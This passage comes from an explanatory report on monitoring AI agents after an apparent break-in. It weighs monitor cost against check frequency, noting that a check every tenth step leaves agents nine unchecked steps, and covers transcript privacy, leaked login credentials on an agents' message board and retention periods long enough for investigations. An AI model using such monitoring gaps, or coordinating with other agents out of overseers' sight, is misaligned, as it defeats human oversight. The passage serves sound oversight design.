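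Reviewing everything is also expensive. With the token counts used earlier for step limits, a monitor that rereads the whole history after each of 50 steps processes as many input tokens as the agent does. Checking after every tenth step cuts this by about 88%, but the agent can take up to nine more steps before the next check. The investigators used about $400,000 in free model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Continuous monitoring could cost much less, because that sum covers repeated searches and the analysis of the messages.

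Full records create a privacy risk. These agents were working on tests, and OpenAI reports no effect on customer data, so it could show outsiders complete transcripts without exposing customers. But an office agent's transcripts may contain medical letters, salaries or private messages, and a monitor has to read them to judge what the agent is doing. The message board also included working login credentials, which anyone with a copy of the board could have used until the owners replaced them.

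An operator can reduce this risk by erasing the contents early, as aiAuthZ does, while keeping the identifiers and the links between messages. Investigators could still tell which sessions belong together, but not what the agents told each other. The contents have to be kept long enough for slow investigations. The outside investigators received their largest set of transcripts on August 15, 33 days after the break-in ended. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, that set would have been gone unless someone had suspended the deletion in time.
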